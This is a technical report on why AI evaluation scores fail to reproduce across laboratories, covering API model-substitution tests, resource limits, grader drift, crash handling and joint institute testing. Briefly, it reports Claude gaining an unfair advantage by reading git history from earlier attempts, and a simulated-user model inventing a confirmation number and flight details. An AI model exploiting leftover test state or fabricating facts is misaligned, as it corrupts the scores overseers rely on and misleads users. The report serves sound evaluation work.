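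Statistical tests that compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy are more sensitive, but can wrongly flag a legitimate difference as fraud. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) takes samples from both and tests whether they could come from the same distribution. The rank-based uniformity test, as described in *DiFR* (2025), compares each answer from the service with about 100 from a local copy. When a provider had added hidden instructions to the right model, the two tests wrongly rejected it 67% and 53% of the time, according to Parikh's summary of *AgentProv*. The tests can also miss real changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), model equality testing usually had only slightly more than a 5% chance of detecting quantised versions of smaller models, about the same as its false-alarm rate.

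*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for legitimate differences between hosts. It looks for services that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. For each answer, it uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

The sums run over the answer's tokens, where s is how surprising a token is under the local copy's predictions, H is the average surprise those predictions imply at that point, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. A different temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the answers' scores together, so the test first adjusts the copy's temperature until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. That count must exceed the count the real model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

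With 200 requests, the *API-TAIL* test wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time across 26 services. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same allowance for honest differences, the two older tests detected nothing. But in one setting, *API-TAIL* never detected a previous version of the same model answering 10% of requests, and updates between close versions are the kind of change a regulator most needs to notice.

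The method also needs a copy of the weights, which a laboratory usually doesn't have for a closed model. The laboratory can instead check whether the service has changed since an earlier date. Chauvin and colleagues search for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied, and send those prompts again later. The near-ties that make answers hard to reproduce help here, because even a tiny change to the model can change which token it returns. Their method worked on most of the services they tried and cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests with the same access. If an API also reveals token probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that can detect a change as small as one additional training step.

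These tests can detect a change without showing whether it matters. A new GPU, for example, might register as a change without affecting the supplier's score. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a service that runs such checks continuously and logs when each model's behaviour changes. A regulator could use a log like this to decide when rerunning the suite is worth paying for.

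### When a regulator can demand identical outputs

Whether the demand is reasonable depends mainly on who controls the machines.

| How the laboratory runs the model | Can it get identical outputs? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| With the weights, on the supplier's type of GPU and software version | Yes, if the serving software supports the model | About 60% more time in Thinking Machines Lab's test |
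| With the weights, on a different type of NVIDIA GPU | Almost, with a few answers still differing | Slower 32-bit calculations |
| With the weights, on another manufacturer's chips | Nobody has shown this yet | Unknown |
| Through a provider's API | No, unless the provider offers a deterministic mode | The provider would have to run slower software |

Where identical outputs are possible, they are most useful for checking the supplier's records. A laboratory could choose 20 of the 500 stored answers at random and regenerate them with the same settings. If the text matches, the supplier almost certainly used the model and settings it reported. If it doesn't, something in the two setups differs, and the laboratory can look for the cause.

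Identical outputs are less useful for judging the score, and could make selective reporting harder to spot. A supplier could run the suite with ten different seeds and submit the best result, which every laboratory could then reproduce exactly. The regulator should therefore have the laboratory choose some new seeds after the supplier has submitted its results. Each repeat of the most dangerous prompts must also use a new seed, because running a prompt 22 times with the same seed would produce the same answer 22 times and could miss an occasional leak.

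For a model behind an API, the regulator should ask for scores that agree within a margin instead of identical text. The laboratory should name the host and the exact model version in its report, and test for changes in the service immediately before and after running the suite. If the service changed in between, the laboratory should run the suite again.

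## How cloud infrastructure and test pipelines change the score

A laboratory can test the energy supplier's model twice without changing it and get different scores, because the score also depends on whether the billing database works, whether the model has enough memory and time to finish each task, and whether the grader applies the same standard in every run. Engineers control most of these conditions but often don't report them.

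### Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) provides the best measurement of this effect. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, and got scores that didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

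The discrepancy came from how Anthropic's cluster enforced resource limits. Software that runs containers has two separate settings. The guaranteed allocation is what the machine reserves for a container in advance, and the kill limit is the point at which the machine shuts the container down. Anthropic's cluster set both to the memory and processing power that Terminal-Bench recommends for each task. If the recommendation was 4 GB of memory, the machine would shut down a container that briefly needed 4.1 GB. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

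Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendation (1x) to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to 3x, the extra resources mainly kept containers from crashing during brief spikes in memory use. This removed false failures but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost four, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents using approaches that the limits had ruled out, so the test had become easier.

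In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of standard Python packages. This works with generous memory, but with tight memory the container crashes during installation, before the agent has written any code. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory, so the memory limit affects which ones pass.

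The lack of a significant difference at 3x doesn't establish that the scores agree. Anthropic puts the spread across the moderate settings at just under two points, which is too large to pass an equivalence test with a one-point margin.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each with different amounts of memory. The score was only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. SWE-bench tasks use fewer resources, and a customer-service model that looks up tariffs probably uses fewer still. Other Claude models showed the same pattern on Terminal-Bench to varying degrees, but Anthropic has not tested other companies' models rigorously.

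Anthropic recommends that test designers specify both settings for every task. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb spikes, but narrow enough that scores at the two settings differ only by noise. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead measure the resources that the test software and a reference solution (an answer known to be correct) need, and set limits at least 1.5 times as high. This ensures that the task is possible, but two laboratories with different limits may still get different scores.

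Testers don't yet follow a common practice for setting resource limits. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two language models, reports allowing every Terminal-Bench task 32 processors, 48 GB of memory and three hours. Those limits should prevent many false failures, but they make the scores hard to compare with those from a laboratory that enforces the recommended amounts.

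### Time limits and slow APIs

Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, their repaired version of the benchmark, ran out of time. With the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in a simpler one called Terminus-2. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to five. This suggests that Terminus-2 scored lower mostly because it was slower.

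When a test has a time limit, the speed of the API affects the score. On the long engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench* (2026), run with shortened limits, the GPT models typically spent 93% to 99% of their time in model calls, and the Claude models 32% to 73%. If an API responded half as fast, an agent that spends nearly all its time on model calls would complete about half as many steps, while an agent that spends its time running programs would lose much less. Heavy traffic at the provider could therefore change which of two models scores higher. Anthropic has noticed pass rates varying with the time of day, but hasn't measured the effect formally.

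A laboratory can't always fix this by allowing more time, because extending a limit mentioned in the supplier's prompts changes the test. In *OWE-Bench*, the agent's instructions state the time limit, and changing it affected both how long agents worked and how well they scored.

One alternative is to simulate the clock. *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing agents, has a mode in which every action counts as exactly one second, however long the model took. Scores on its time-sensitive tasks rose in this mode, especially for reasoning models. Simulated time makes reruns fairer but hides slowness that a real customer would notice.

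Laboratories can also use their existing logs to check whether a time limit is too tight. *AlphaDiana* (2026) rescored completed attempts at reasoning problems as if the time limit had been lower, counting late answers as failures. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, at least one lower limit kept 99% of the original accuracy, which suggests that the original limit was longer than necessary. If a slightly lower limit would have changed the supplier's score, the limit is too tight for a fair rerun. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends publishing the success rate at each deadline, along with the hardware.

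### Parallel runs, retries and the network

Harnesses usually run many tasks at once to save time. The tasks then compete for the same machines, and outside services may reject requests. In the Laguna tests, parallel runs hit the rate limits of the public registries that tasks download software from. Eight tasks in SWE-bench Verified also call a public website, httpbin.org, which can return errors under heavy load. The engineers stored copies of the software on their own systems and ran a local stand-in for the website.

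Some network faults are permanent. One SWE-bench Verified task has tests that load a page from w3.org, which now rejects the request, so an agent could write correct code and still fail. A laboratory that blocks network access to stop agents from looking up answers can cause the same kind of failure, unless it first saves a local copy of whatever the tests need.

Retrying after a temporary error is sensible, but the harness must retry only when the infrastructure caused the error. If a model passes each prompt 90% of the time and the harness retries every failure once, the score rises to about 99%. The suite should therefore list the errors that allow a retry, and the harness should log every attempt, including those it discards.

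Attempts can also affect each other through leftover files. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history from earlier attempts. Starting each attempt in a fresh container prevents this. Several attempts may also fail together when a shared machine runs out of memory. The usual standard error formula assumes independent results, so it would then make the score look more precise than it is.

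### Packages, datasets and passwords that change

A suite can stop working without anyone editing it. Engineers build a container from a file of instructions called a Dockerfile, which often names a package without a version number, so a build in June may install different software from one in January. The Dockerfile may also start from another container identified by a tag, such as "latest", which its publisher can move to new contents at any time. Identifying that container by its digest is safer, because a digest is calculated from the contents and changes whenever they do.

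People and language models reviewed the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 before its release, but Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. In 12 of these, something outside the benchmark, such as a package, an API or a web page, had changed after release. When they repaired the tasks and retested 19 agents, scores changed by up to 12 points.

Five tasks whose tests had rejected valid solutions accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks, so most of that change did not come from drift. An earlier repair by the Chinese developer Z.ai, which Buchanan and colleagues cite, is a better guide to the effect of the environment. Fixing the environments alone changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.5 points.

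The repairs left the agents in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). This is reassuring for someone choosing between models but doesn't help a regulator with a fixed pass mark, because several agents could move from a fail to a pass without any change in the order.

A very small update can cause a large failure. *SiliconBench* (2026), which tests software for running models on desktop computers, reports that updating the MLX library from version 0.31.1 to 0.31.2 broke three serving programs. One wouldn't compile and another hit an error, so those failures were obvious. The third returned no tokens, and a harness that doesn't check for blank answers would mark them wrong.

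*Taming the Drift* (2026) sorted 1,040 cases of Dockerfile drift by cause and traced 65.4% to the application's own packages and build steps. Auditors can check these first, but the figure doesn't measure how often test suites break.

Fixing every version number helps, but the versions must also be right. One SWE-bench Verified task specified a version of a Python tool that printed a deprecation warning, and the grader counted the warning as a failure until the Laguna engineers chose an older version. Containers also normally use the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. Another task failed every time in the Laguna sandbox because the kernel there did not report a closed connection in the way the test required. Two laboratories could therefore install identical containers and still get different results on that task.

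The most useful check is to run the reference solution before testing any model. If an answer known to be correct fails, the problem is in the environment. Buchanan and colleagues adopted this check because the cheaper AI reviewers they tried often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. The supplier could write a short script that processes a refund correctly in the test database, and run it before each test. The check would miss a change that leaves the script working but breaks another valid way to issue the refund.

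Datasets need versioning just as software does. After Terminal-Bench 2 was repaired, a score labelled only with that name could refer to either of two sets of tasks. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that the original SWE-bench paper gives no release tag for the benchmark, no grader version and no evaluation date. When agents research questions on the live web, the correct answers can change. A laboratory can record a digest of the test files and keep a dated copy of any web pages that the correct answers depend on.

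Expired credentials can be more misleading. If the password for the supplier's test database expires halfway through a run, every later refund prompt fails, and an auditor would notice that the failures all begin at the same minute. But the prompts that try to extract account numbers would all pass, because the model would no longer have access to any account numbers to leak. The overall score might fall while the score on these leak tests, its most important part, rose even though the model was no better at protecting account numbers.

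Location can also affect the score, because a provider may offer different model versions or filters in different regions, and websites can show different content to visitors from different countries. The laboratory should fix and report the region, and confirm before and after the run that each tool returns a known piece of data.

### Prompt formats and answer parsing

Researchers dealt with irreproducible scores well before agents became common. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe three years of work on the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source program for running standard benchmarks. They compared two common ways to ask the multiple-choice science questions in the ARC benchmark. In the "cloze" style, the harness measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer.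 In the other style, the prompt lists lettered options and the model chooses a letter.

| Model | Cloze style | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |

The format that raised Mixtral's score by almost 25 points lowered GPT-NeoX's by 11. On an easier set of ARC questions, GPT-NeoX scored 72.4% in the cloze style and 26.5% with lettered options, about the same as guessing. Someone who saw only the second score would conclude that the model knew almost nothing, when the problem was the answer format.

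Separate teams have written their own versions of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison in which three of these versions gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently. The final score also depends on the averaging method, since averaging over all the questions gives a result several points away from averaging the 57 subject scores.

These models are old, and newer ones probably cope better with unfamiliar formats, but formatting mistakes still ruin tests. In April 2026, an AI agent that helps maintain *SiliconBench* found that one program had loaded the Qwen3 model without the markers from its chat template. The harness couldn't parse about 92% of the model's answers on a classification task. Loading the model from a source that included the template fixed the problem.

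Parsing is the step in which the harness finds the final answer in the model's text, usually by searching for a pattern. A strict pattern can reject correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Anthropic made these changes together, so the two scores don't show how much parsing contributed.

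Biderman and colleagues recommend releasing the exact evaluation code and prompts, and saving every output. Saved outputs are especially useful because a second laboratory can apply its own parser to them without running the model again. If the supplier's report also counted unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, a regulator would see a parsing fault immediately.

### When the grader changes between runs

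A grader that is a language model can change when its provider updates it, even if the supplier's model and prompts stay the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much difference a new version makes. Twelve models graded 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The experiment included five pairs of older and newer models.

| Change of grader | Change in average score |
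|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and their direction was unpredictable. Sonnet's scores rose after one update and fell sharply after the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen pupils' scores fall by 133 points for essays of the same quality. Repeating the grading with one version wouldn't reveal this, because each version gave fairly consistent scores.

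A grader's harshness matters most when there is a pass mark. With a mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged against human graders. Sunkavalli then corrected its scores by their average difference from human scores on 100 essays. A simple correction like this fixes the average but not the individual decisions. Wrongful failures fell to 10%, but 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed.

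Since Sunkavalli used models through a cloud service, some of the differences may come from the serving stack. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* avoids this problem by using downloadable models with fixed weights to score research proposals. The new version of Qwen scored more leniently than the old one. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different, specific comment on each. Its average score rose only slightly, so comparing averages alone would not have revealed that its scores no longer separated good proposals from bad ones.

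The same paper recommends a different response to each kind of change. If every score moves by the same amount, the tester can correct for it. If the order of the answers changes, the tester has to regrade them all with the new version. If nearly all the scores become identical, the tester should not use the new grader for that task. About 200 grading calls on a fixed set of examples were enough to distinguish these cases. The examples have to come from the task being graded, because the faulty Mistral grader still worked properly on code reviews.

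A smaller set can detect a simple shift. Regrading 20 essays with both versions would detect four of Sunkavalli's five changes at least 86% of the time, though the smallest change would require about 100 essays. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a similar set of human-graded answers to tell whether the grader or the product changed. Because the answers in the set never change, only a change in the grader can alter their scores. This method correctly identified a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. Many quiet updates are smaller than that switch and may be harder to detect.

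The check also needs a suitable statistical test. Many teams run an ordinary test at the 5% level every time a new result arrives, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. Li found that this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed.

When two laboratories disagree about the supplier's model, they can check whether their graders differ by having the second laboratory regrade the first one's stored answers. If laboratory A's grader passed 480 of them and laboratory B's passes only 469, the graders differ, though other things may differ too. Using a fixed version of the grader is a good precaution, but that version may not stay available. A provider withdrew one of Sunkavalli's graders partway through the study and refused all 12 test requests that followed.

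### Scatter and bias

Some faults make scores vary randomly from run to run, which adds to the random error, e, in ISO's model. Others push every score in the same direction, which adds to the laboratory's bias, B.

Many infrastructure faults both shift the average score and make it vary between runs. Suppose the supplier's model would pass 96% of its prompts on a system without faults, but 5.8% of attempts crash at random, as in Anthropic's strictest setting. If the harness counts crashes as failures, the average score falls to 90.4% (0.96 × 0.942). The crash rate also varies from run to run by about one percentage point. Averaging more runs would smooth out that variation but leave the score 5.6 points too low.

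Crashes lower the score more here than in Anthropic's experiment because the supplier's prompts are easier. The model nearly always passes them, so almost every crash turns a pass into a failure. On harder tasks, many of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

| Fault | What an auditor would see | Usual effect on the pass rate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill limit too low | Out-of-memory errors | Lowers it | Set the allocation and kill limit separately |
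| Slow API | Unfinished attempts, often at busy times | Lowers it by varying amounts | Log waiting time and rescore at other limits |
| Too many parallel requests | Bursts of refused requests | Lowers it by varying amounts | Run fewer at once and retry listed errors |
| Leftover files | Later attempts beat earlier ones | Often raises it | Start each attempt in a fresh container |
| Missing web page | One task fails for every model | Lowers it by a fixed amount | Store a copy |
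| Changed package or container | The reference solution fails | Lowers it by a fixed amount | Use digests and tested versions |
| Changed dataset | File digests differ | Either direction | Publish a version number and digest |
| Expired credential | Failures begin at one moment | Lowers it, but can raise safety scores | Check each tool before and after |
| Different region | Results differ by location | Either direction | Fix and report the region |
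| Wrong template or parser | Many unreadable answers | Usually lowers it | Read raw outputs |
| Updated grader | Stored answers get new scores | Either direction | Regrade a fixed set |

A supplier has a strong reason to find faults that lower its score but little reason to look for faults that raise it. The regulator's laboratory should therefore spend more of its time on faults that raise the score, such as leftover files, lenient graders and safety prompts that passed because a tool was broken.

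### Should crashed runs count?

Suppose the laboratory runs the supplier's 500 prompts and the model passes 460, fails 20 and crashes on 20. The score depends on how the laboratory handles the crashes.

| Treatment of the 20 crashes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 460 / 500 | 92.0% |
| Drop them from the total | 460 / 480 | 95.8% |
| Rerun them, and half pass | 470 / 500 | 94.0% |
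| Rerun them, and all pass | 480 / 500 | 96.0% |

With a pass mark of 95%, the supplier fails under the first rule and passes under the second, although the model gave the same answers.

Excluding crashed runs from the score assumes the model would have done as well on those prompts as on the others. That is often wrong, because long conversations use the most memory and time and may also be where the model makes the most mistakes. Counting crashes as failures is fair when the agent caused them, for instance by repeating the same step until time ran out, but not when the laboratory's own network failed.

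Published papers differ in how they handle timeouts and rate limits. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) stops any attempt after two hours and counts it as unresolved, and *AlphaDiana* also keeps timed-out attempts in the total. *ARE* leaves out some experiments in which rate limits on outside models lowered the scores, because the researchers couldn't reproduce them. Each choice is defensible, but a supplier that chooses after seeing the results can pick the rule that lets it pass. The suite should state the rule in advance, just as the regulator should fix the margin in advance.

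The laboratory should count a crash as a failure if the agent caused it, and otherwise fix the fault and rerun the prompt. It should also report the number of crashes of each kind. If it can't rerun the prompts, it can calculate the score twice, first counting them all as failures and then as passes. Here the two scores, 92.0% and 96.0%, fall on opposite sides of the pass mark, so the run is inconclusive.

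Prompts that test for leaked account numbers need a stricter rule. If the grader only searches the answer for an account number, it will pass a blank answer caused by a crash. The regulator can't learn from that pass whether the model leaks data, so the laboratory should rerun the prompt until the model answers.

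## What happens when a second laboratory runs the suite, and what it must be given

Government testing institutes have tried to get the same score from the same model, and they ran into trouble with parsing and token limits. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download. The tests were a pilot for what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). One was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

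All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but the scores they measured differed by more than five percentage points, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The institutes then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found two differences between their harnesses. The harnesses extracted the final answer differently, and they set different limits on how many tokens the model could write, which matters because a model that runs out of tokens stops before it has stated its answer.

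After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% in the UK and 96.4% in the US. The model hadn't changed, but under the energy supplier's 95% pass mark, Singapore's verdict would have gone from a fail to a pass.

The UK would still have failed the model. Its score remained 1.6 points from the US score, about twice the standard error of the difference, so the gap may not be due to chance. The US and Singapore, which ended 0.2 points apart, had used the same eight examples. Different examples in the UK might explain the remaining gap, but the pilot didn't test this.

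The institutes' scores also differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The UK got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7, on a scale from 0 to 100. This time the institutes had varied their prompts on purpose, to see how much difference it made. The US institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions. The other two gave the model basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples.

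Laboratories should not expect debugging to close the gap between a score obtained with basic instructions and one obtained with carefully refined instructions, because the two scores measure different things. For a customer-service model, the regulator would want the test to use the instructions that customers will encounter. But once the results are in, a laboratory can easily describe a mistake as a deliberate choice, or the reverse. Singapore AISI reports that the institutes discussed preregistering experiments and agreeing beforehand how to report negative results, which would make mistakes and choices easier to tell apart.

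### Testing agents in nine languages

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the Network's third joint exercise, which moved on to testing agents. The participants divided much of the work among themselves instead of rerunning the same tests independently. In the part on fraud and leaked information, Singapore ran the main tests, and the other participants translated tasks and checked the grading. France and Korea also tried their own variations.

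Even so, the exercise shows how much material an agent test needs. It used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools across nine languages. Some of the public datasets it drew on use a language model to imitate tools, so an agent that makes the same request twice can get two different replies. The participants replaced these imitations with tools they wrote by hand, to treat agents in every language consistently.

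Grading was less consistent. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two language models used as graders disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks. In most languages, the models graded more leniently than the humans. The true disagreement may be larger, because the annotators could see the models' grades.

The cybersecurity part came closer to a controlled experiment. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on two hacking benchmarks. They first ran a common baseline to check that their setups matched. It used a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then varied specific settings.

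Most of the changes made little difference. Altering one prompt or one tool had no significant effect on the success rate, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. These results do not necessarily contradict the 2024 pilot, where small differences in method mattered a great deal. A token limit matters only if it is low enough to cut answers short, and 2.5 million tokens evidently was not. The exercise also had few models, few variations and limited statistical power, so the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that prompts don't matter.

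The agents also ran into bugs in their virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate an agent from the real one) on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. These bugs didn't necessarily cause the failures, since the agents could still have solved the tasks another way. UK AISI thinks the bugs may have lowered the measured success rates, and suggests considering whether to leave out tasks that agents repeatedly fail because of them. A laboratory that received the same virtual machine would reproduce the bugs along with the score. It should therefore check that every task is solvable and decide which tasks to leave out before it compares results.

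### Singapore and Korea build separate harnesses

The closest published test of an independent rerun for agents is in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026), a report by the Singapore and Korean institutes. Both institutes tested the same three agents on the same 12 tasks, such as handling a refund or preparing for a new employee's arrival, and ran each task ten times per agent. They shared the grading criteria and the grading model, but each built its own harness and tools.

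The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and handled all the data safely. Each institute designed six of the tasks, and both ran all 12.

| Tasks | Agent | Result in Singapore | Result in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Designed by Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Designed by Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Designed by Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
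| Designed by Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Designed by Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two percentages are within five points of each other. That is encouraging, but each percentage comes from 60 runs or slightly fewer, so the 90% confidence interval for a typical gap extends about 12 points either way, which is too wide to establish agreement within five points.

The remaining gap, 23 points for agent B on Singapore's tasks, is hard to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.01), even allowing for the fact that it is the largest of six gaps. Nearly all of it comes from correctness. Agent B handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, but was fully correct in 35 of Singapore's and 21 of Korea's. A regulator concerned only with leaks would have considered this result reproduced. Baek and colleagues conclude that the scores show "the difficulty of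 reproducibility on the same test dataset" with independently built harnesses.

Part of the difference on Korea's tasks comes from how the institutes limited runs and counted unfinished ones. Singapore's harness stopped an agent after 60 steps and Korea's after 150 messages, and one step can produce several messages. On these tasks, 17 of Singapore's 180 runs hit the limit, and Singapore left them out of its percentages. Korea had no such runs. If Singapore had counted its 17 as failures, its three results would have been 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, each within one run of Korea's. The institutes' results were therefore closer than their published percentages suggest, but they needed a common rule for unfinished runs.

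An agent that fails early may never reach the point where it could leak anything, so Baek and colleagues mark the relevant safety criteria "not applicable" and leave them out of the safety score. For agent C on Korea's tasks, this removed 2.5% of the criteria in Singapore and 19.1% in Korea. The safety scores were similar, 84.6% and 80.2%, but Korea's covered noticeably fewer criteria. Two laboratories should therefore compare how much each one tested as well as their scores.

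Both institutes used a language model to play the human user, and it did not always keep to that role. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, it started acting as the assistant. In one of Korea's flight-booking runs, the agent couldn't find the reservation details and asked for them, and the simulated user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price. If the energy supplier's suite includes a simulated customer, the laboratory also needs the version and instructions of the model that plays the customer.

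The grading worked much better than in the earlier exercise. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grading model on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea. Baek and colleagues had written narrow yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email disclosed an API key rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". These figures are not quite comparable with those from the earlier exercise, which counted disagreements over whole tasks. Agreement over whole runs in Singapore was 91.7%, still a clear improvement, though the tasks and models also differed.

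### The handover package

These exercises show fairly directly what the supplier must hand over. Each item in the table is something two laboratories could otherwise set differently without noticing. The last column compares the list with the July 2026 guide to automated evaluations from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Item | What the supplier would provide | Does the Network's guide ask for it? |
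|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider and exact version, or a hash of the weights | Version and provider, but no hash |
| Software | Container digest and exact version of every package | Only the exact version of the test code |
| Test data | Version number and digest of the prompts and test database | Version number |
| Prompts | Full text, chat template and the simulated customer's instructions | Prompt templates |
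| Inference settings | Temperature, seeds, token limit and reasoning effort | Yes |
| Resources | Guaranteed memory, kill limit, and time and step limits | No |
| Grader | Model version, criteria and parser | Yes |
| Logs | Every attempt, including discarded ones | Yes, for both the model and the grader |
| Agreement rule | The margin and the treatment of unfinished runs | No |

A hash of the weights works like the container digest, because it changes if even one weight does. It is much better evidence of a model's identity than its name, but the laboratory can check it only if it has the weights. The resource entry needs both a minimum and a maximum because the score can depend on how strictly a machine enforces its limits, as Anthropic's experiment with Terminal-Bench showed.

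Some things can't go into a package. Korea's harness connected agents to a live workspace on the messaging service Slack because a local copy would have been hard to build. The two institutes ran local stand-ins for most other tools, which also let them control the dates in the data. The supplier should likewise use a local stand-in for its billing database, so that the laboratory gets the same customers and debts.

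The guide omits containers and resource limits largely because it doesn't cover agents, and it has no agreement rule because it doesn't cover how to interpret results. But it goes further than the table by recommending that evaluators label each log as a debugging, development or final run and record which settings they tried and rejected. If evaluators label the logs honestly, a regulator could see that the supplier's 96.2% came after nine other attempts.

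For agents, the Network's guide refers readers to several documents, including NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026. NIST took comments on it until 31 March but had not finalized it when the guide cited it in July, and still has not. The draft covers agents and the analysis and reporting of results, so it fills some of the gaps in the guide.

The two documents agree partly because they share origins. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the members' preliminary consensus after a meeting in San Diego reflected many of NIST's own efforts, including the draft. A supplier that cited both would be citing much the same advice. NIST intends its practices to be voluntary, so a regulator that wanted the full package would have to require it in its own rules.

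Other guidance is less useful here. The Network's guide recommends RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* for studies of uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's ability to do something. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 2027, covers the same kind of study ("SI" is the US government's current term for AI). A laboratory needs new participants to rerun an uplift study, so installing a container isn't enough. ISO and IEC are drafting a standard, 42119-8, for assessing systems that answer text prompts with text. The supplier can't use this standard to show that its package is complete until the standard is final.

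Members are still working on the harder cases. Participants at the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul raised open questions about evaluating agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide leaves open which of its practices a laboratory with little money should put first. The pilot suggests code and full logs, because the three institutes used them to find their mistake.

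### How much developers actually report

Very few published results come with anything like this package. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,843 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each result included a minimal set of details for reproducing it, mainly settings such as temperature, maximum output length and prompt template. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The other 3.5% might still lack a container, resource limits or a grader version.

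Where a developer and a third party had reported comparable results, the third parties supplied 16.6% of the details and the developers supplied none. These figures cover only public reporting, not what developers give regulators in private. Contributors may also have lost some details when copying results into the shared database that the survey draws on.

Even a benchmark's name may not identify which test was run. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH". The score, reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis, is actually for MATH-500, one of several tests in the MATH family. A second laboratory given only the name "MATH" could run the wrong test.

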